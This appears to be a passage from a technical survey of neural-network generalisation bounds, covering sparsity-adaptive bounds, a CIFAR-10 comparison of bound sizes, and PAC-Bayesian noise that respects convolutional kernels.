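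If one layer dominates the sum, everything in the square brackets ends up with the exponent p/(p + 2), as in the rank-sparse bound. This exponent is at most one third, because p is at most 1. For ten layers with constant 2, the other nine layers contribute a factor of 512 to the 2017 bound, but only 8 to this one at p = 1 and 3.5 at p = 0.5. The same exponent reduces the effect of image size. The 1,024 positions of a 32 × 32 image contribute a factor of 32 to V_i, and therefore at most about 3 to the bound. A second version uses loss augmentation to replace the constants of the earlier layers with measured patch lengths.

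As p approaches 0 in every layer, the main term becomes

√( (L/n) · (number of non-zero weights) ).

For dense networks, Nong and Ledent also prove this limit directly, by applying a counting bound to every level of sparsity at once. They illustrate the improvement on an idealised dense layer of width d with h non-zero weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the layer contributes √(h/n) to their bound, compared with √(d²/n) when all weights are counted and √(hd/n) in the norm-based bounds of 2017. With d = 1,000 and h = 10,000, counting all weights requires 100 times as many examples as their bound, and the norm-based bounds require 1,000 times as many.

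The network from Long and Sedghi's identity example has ten layers and 368,640 weights. With 50,000 training images, the bound's main term would be 8.6 if all the weights were non-zero and 1.9 if 5% were. It would fall below 1 only if fewer than 5,000 weights (1.4%) were non-zero. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

The new bounds depend on the weights themselves rather than on their distance from initialisation. Random initial weights are almost all non-zero, so the difference between the trained and initial weights is sparse only if training leaves most weights unchanged. Explaining generalisation by sparsity therefore means giving up the older explanation that networks generalise because their weights stay close to their initial values.

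### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Nong and Ledent tested their bounds on networks with three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 256 channels, followed by five dense layers. They varied the width of the dense layers from 400 to 1,000 and trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the sum of √|w| over the weights, which pushes small weights towards zero. They compared their bounds with the rank-sparse bounds and with the parameter-counting bound of Graf and colleagues, choosing the best p for each layer by a line search.

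Both adaptive bounds were much smaller than the parameter-counting bound and depended less on width. A dense layer between two layers of width 400 has 160,000 weights, and one between layers of width 1,000 has a million, so counting alone makes such a layer's contribution 2.5 times larger. With loss augmentation, which makes the norm-based part smaller, the line search returned larger values of p. This is expected if the bounds rely on norms or counts according to which is smaller.

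The comparison omits the logarithmic terms, replacing those that contain a product of norms with √L. In the one-layer example, the formula with ‖A‖_p gives a smaller value than plain counting without the logarithms, but a value about six times larger once they are included. A trained network could have a more favourable distribution of weights, but the ranking needs checking with constants and logarithms included. The penalty also produces the structure that makes the bound smaller, so the experiment does not show how sparse an ordinarily trained network is. Only the dense layers changed in size, so the experiment provides little evidence about the convolutional part of the theorem. Nong and Ledent describe the bounds as still vacuous for large, deep networks.

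### Noise that respects the kernel

PAC-Bayesian bounds can exploit convolutional structure through the choice of noise. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, from January 2026, builds on the 2017 theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues, which covers convolutions only by treating them as general matrices.

A layer's contribution to the bound is the noise's spectral norm divided by its standard deviation σ, times the weights' Frobenius norm. For the layer of 64 orthogonal filters, independent noise on the unrolled matrix makes this about 256 · 256 = 65,536. Adding the noise to the kernel instead gives every position the same noise. The noise's frequency response is then a 64 × 64 random matrix whose entries have standard deviation 3σ, so its spectral norm is about 24σ up to logarithms. The kernel's Frobenius norm is 8, so the contribution falls to about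 192.

The 2017 bound of Pitas and colleagues already used kernel norms, and the covering bounds of 2019 and 2022 also give 192 here when the brightness is spread evenly. Sharing the noise therefore avoids counting filters repeatedly, but the product of Lipschitz constants stays outside the logarithm, with an exponent of 1.
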